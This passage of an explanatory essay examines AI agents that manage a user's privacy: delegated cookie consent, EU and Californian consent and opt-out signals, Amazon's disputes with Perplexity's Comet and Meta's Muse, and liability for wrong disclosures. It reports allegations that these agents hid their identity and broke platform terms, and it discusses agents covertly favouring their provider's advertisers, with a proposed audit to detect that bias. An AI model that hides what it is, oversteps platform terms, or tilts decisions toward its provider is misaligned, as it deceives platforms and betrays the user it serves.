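- "Accept analytics cookies on news sites" names a purpose but leaves the companies open. It probably isn't specific enough, since Peter can't know who will receive his data.
- "Let this newspaper count my visits, as described in the notice I just read, and nothing else" identifies the company, the data and the purpose. Here the agent is close to a messenger, and Peter has a good case that the consent is his own.

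Even the last instruction is no longer enough if the newspaper adds a new purpose, and the agent would then have to ask Peter again. For health data, it would be safer for Peter to make the express statement himself.

The newspaper has a problem too, because the GDPR requires it to be able to show that Peter consented. His agent's click may look exactly like his own, and the newspaper can't see the instruction behind it. A careful agent would therefore record his instruction, the version of the notice he read and the time. It would also let him withdraw consent as easily as he gave it.

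If the agent asked Peter about every consent banner, it would bring back the overload it was supposed to remove. In a better design, the agent refuses optional tracking automatically and asks him only if refusing would make him lose something he wants. The agent can explain the choice and fill in the form, but he makes the final click.

### The dispute over a European consent signal

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Its Article 88b would have allowed automated signals to replace many cookie banners. The privacy organisation noyb argues that users could still have given consent for particular websites and purposes, according to CADE Project's *noyb says EU Council move could keep cookie banners*. This matters because iubenda's *Browser-level consent signals* identifies the need for specific consent as the main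 reason a consent signal is harder to design than an opt-out.

The Council, which represents the member states, removed the provision from its draft on 18 June 2026, as PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* reports. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) had supported it as a simpler way for people to be informed and give their consent. In IAB Europe's *Joint statement Digital Omnibus Article 88b*, the advertising industry objects that a choice made away from the website loses its context, because the website can't explain that personalised advertising pays for a free service. The industry also argues that small publishers could lose revenue.

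The industry is right that context matters, because a user who refuses everything in advance may not know what a particular website offers in return. But a banner also lets the website decide how to present the choice. In September, a coalition of 19 organisations, businesses and academics asked the EU to restore the provision. Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* that the coalition wants signals to bind each company for each purpose, which would answer part of the objection about specificity.

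The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Under that position, a website would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). This would make automated refusal more useful, because each refusal would stop a website's requests for four months. But the European Parliament still had no position in late October, and Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described its camps as far apart earlier that month. Developers can't yet rely on either change.

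### Automated refusal in California

US privacy law tends to let companies use data until a person objects, so automating the objection can be very useful. Kochar and colleagues describe how Global Privacy Control gained the legal backing that earlier browser signals lacked. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, people can use it to opt out of the sale and sharing of their personal information. The attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have taken enforcement action over the signal, and companies' compliance is improving slowly.

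Some browsers, such as Firefox, already support the signal. A Californian law will require Chrome, Safari, Edge and the other major browsers to build in an opt-out signal by the start of 2027, as iubenda explains. Peter would turn it on once, and the browser would send it to every website he visits. This is a fixed rule, so nobody has to predict what he wants.

Morel and Fischer-Hübner explain that this signal can't express valid consent under the GDPR because people can only use it to opt out. Kochar and colleagues think it can still be used under EU law. These views are compatible if European companies treat the signal as a refusal or an objection.

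An opt-out doesn't remove data that companies already hold. California's Delete Act of 2023 addresses this for data brokers, companies that sell information about people they don't deal with directly. Since January 2026, residents have been able to send one deletion request to all registered brokers through a state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform. The brokers had to start processing these requests in August and must check for new ones at least every 45 days. The platform doesn't cover posts on Peter's own social media accounts.

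Californians can appoint an authorised agent to send privacy requests to businesses for them. The state's rules define this agent as a person or a business, so the company behind an AI agent could fill the role, but the software could not. The business receiving the request can ask for proof of the user's permission. For a deletion request, it can also ask the user to confirm the request or verify their identity.

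Each of these methods protects people by refusing or deleting. They suit automation because a mistaken opt-out usually does little harm, and Peter doesn't need a broker's copy of his address. But a deletion request to an online shop could remove purchase records he needs for a warranty, so an agent shouldn't send deletion requests to every company in his inbox without asking him.

### Can a platform block the agent?

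Peter has the right to hide his own posts, but his agent might not be allowed to log in and do it for him. The leading US case concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can shop in a user's password-protected Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that the assistant hadn't identified itself and had broken Amazon's terms.

A district court ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, but stays during the appeal kept the order from taking effect, according to Ballard Spahr (2026). On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The court held that both laws depend on which person gains access to a computer, and that the person who accessed Amazon was the user, because the assistant is "a tool, not a person".

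The technical design was crucial. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes it:

1. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer.
2. It sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for using the website.
4. The user's computer carries them out, so Perplexity never contacts Amazon's servers directly.

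The court left open whether the result would be different for an agent that has more autonomy or contacts a website's servers more directly. An agent that works in Peter's own browser is therefore legally safer for its provider than one that logs in overnight from the provider's servers. But the design that helped Perplexity in court isn't necessarily more private for the user, because it also sends the company screenshots of the user's account. Berrick (2025) warns in *Minding Mindful Machines* that such screenshots can reveal intimate details about a person's life.

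The ruling is also limited because it concerned a temporary order, and the case continues. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that in September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant. But the August ruling said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that users saw a message saying an "unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions they had accepted. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent couldn't see people's passwords. Amazon also filed a new complaint against Perplexity, accusing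 it of misleading the appeals court. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*, Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

Amazon's security concerns are reasonable, since a platform can't easily tell an unidentified agent from an attacker. But platforms also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. Amazon complained that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, and a social network could lose content and visitors if agents hid thousands of old posts.

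Peter should therefore check each platform's terms before he connects an agent. He should also save a copy of his posts first, in case the platform closes his account. If the platform blocks the agent halfway through, he can use the log to find the posts that still need attention.

### Who is responsible for a wrong disclosure?

If the user is the one who accesses the website, the user may also be held responsible. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the court worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability. The court didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for its assistant's actions. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for users and whether Amazon could bring claims against them.

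Suppose Peter's agent publishes a holiday photo with a caption that reveals where Leon was while he was supposed to be ill, and Leon loses his job. The agent can't be sued, so Leon would have to bring any claim against Peter, the agent's provider or the platform. The outcome depends on the country and the facts, but the agent's degree of autonomy changes what each party can be blamed for.

| What the agent did | Peter's part | Possible fault by the provider |
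|---|---|---|
| Suggested posting the photo | He posted it himself | Its advice ignored an obvious risk to Leon |
| Asked for approval | He approved it | The request didn't show the caption or the audience |
| Posted it alone | He chose the agent and set its limits | The agent exceeded the limits, or the provider had set unsafe defaults |

Giving the agent more autonomy doesn't automatically move responsibility from Peter to the provider. If he told the agent to post everything without asking him, he took an obvious risk. But the more the provider's software decides, the harder it is for the provider to claim that it merely followed his instructions.

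Under the GDPR, a company that decides why and how to process personal data is a controller, and one that processes it for a controller is a processor. Kochar and colleagues say it is still unclear how these roles apply to the parts of an agent system. Berrick points out that an agent's action logs can count as personal data, so the provider's own records may create duties too.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office wrote in a January 2026 report on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of agents they develop or use. Spain's data protection agency took a similar position in guidance published in February. Both documents mainly concern organisations, so they are less helpful in the case of a private person such as Peter.

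The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's purely private activities, which would normally include Peter's messages to a friend. The EU's highest court held in 2003 that this exemption doesn't cover publishing information about others on the open internet. The provider can't rely on the exemption for its own processing. If several parties are responsible for the same damage under the GDPR, Leon can claim the full amount from any of them, and they can then divide the cost among themselves.

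The provider's terms may limit what Peter can claim, but Leon, as a third party, never agreed to them. The platform could be at fault if the agent restricted the photo to close friends but the platform showed it to everyone.

People may find it easier to claim compensation when an agent wrongly deletes their data than when it wrongly discloses it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software and counts the destruction of private data as damage. A privacy violation alone isn't enough for a claim under the directive. If a defective agent destroyed Peter's family photos, he might have a claim without proving negligence, but if it published them, he would need to rely on another law.

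### When the provider has other interests

An agent can stay within its limits and still favour the company that provides it. If that company sells advertising, it may earn more when Peter keeps posts public or accepts tracking. Some participants in Marky and colleagues' study disliked recommendations because the assistant might influence their decisions. Their concern applies more to an agent that acts alone, because its user never sees the individual choices.

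Some AI products already include advertising. Kochar and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that advertisers in ChatGPT don't receive conversations or memories. But advertisers can install OpenAI's measurement software on their own websites, where it records page views and purchases and reports them to OpenAI. OpenAI might be able to use a cookie to link this activity to people's ChatGPT accounts. Only 14 of the 29 AI products in the audit documented a way to opt out of the sale or sharing of data for advertising.

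The European consent signal raised a similar conflict. noyb points out that Google lobbied against it, arguing that automated signals could harm online advertising. Google makes Chrome, one of the browsers that would have sent the signal. Users who want independent privacy advice have reason to ask how its provider makes money.

#### A duty of loyalty

The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty of loyalty for companies that people trust with their data. It would bar these companies from using data or designing technology in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. Jack Balkin, another legal scholar, has compared some online companies to doctors and lawyers, who must not use what they learn about their patients and clients against them.

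The comparison fits a privacy agent better than it fits many websites. Peter gives the agent access to his accounts so that it will act for him, and he can't check most of what it does. A better privacy notice wouldn't help much, because even if he knew that the provider sells advertising, he couldn't tell which of 560 decisions that business influenced.

Lina Khan and David Pozen have criticised Balkin's idea. They argue that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, which may conflict with a duty to users, especially if the company depends on targeted advertising. They also fear that a vague duty could distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as limiting that business model or the power of the largest companies.

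Another difficulty is deciding what Peter's best interests are. An agent would be paternalistic if it overrode his wish to share something because privacy is "good for him". A duty for privacy agents should therefore protect the choices he has made rather than the provider's idea of what he ought to want.

Bias can also look like ordinary error. An outside auditor could test for it, without access to Peter's data, by giving the agent pairs of requests that are identical except for the company making them. Suppose the agent approves 60 of 100 requests from its provider's advertising partners and 40 of the same 100 from unrelated companies. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance if the agent treated both groups alike.

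Specific rules would be easier to enforce than a general duty of loyalty. Kochar and colleagues want agents to use data only for the user's task unless the user explicitly allows more, which would rule out advertising by default. Regulators could also forbid companies from paying for influence over an agent's privacy decisions. These rules wouldn't cover every conflict, so a duty of loyalty could still be useful.

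The agent's loyalty to Peter also needs limits, because it can harm other people too. A perfectly loyal agent might ignore Leon and publish the holiday photo because Peter wants it online. The duty of loyalty would have to exclude violating Leon's rights, just as a lawyer's loyalty to a client doesn't permit lying to a court.
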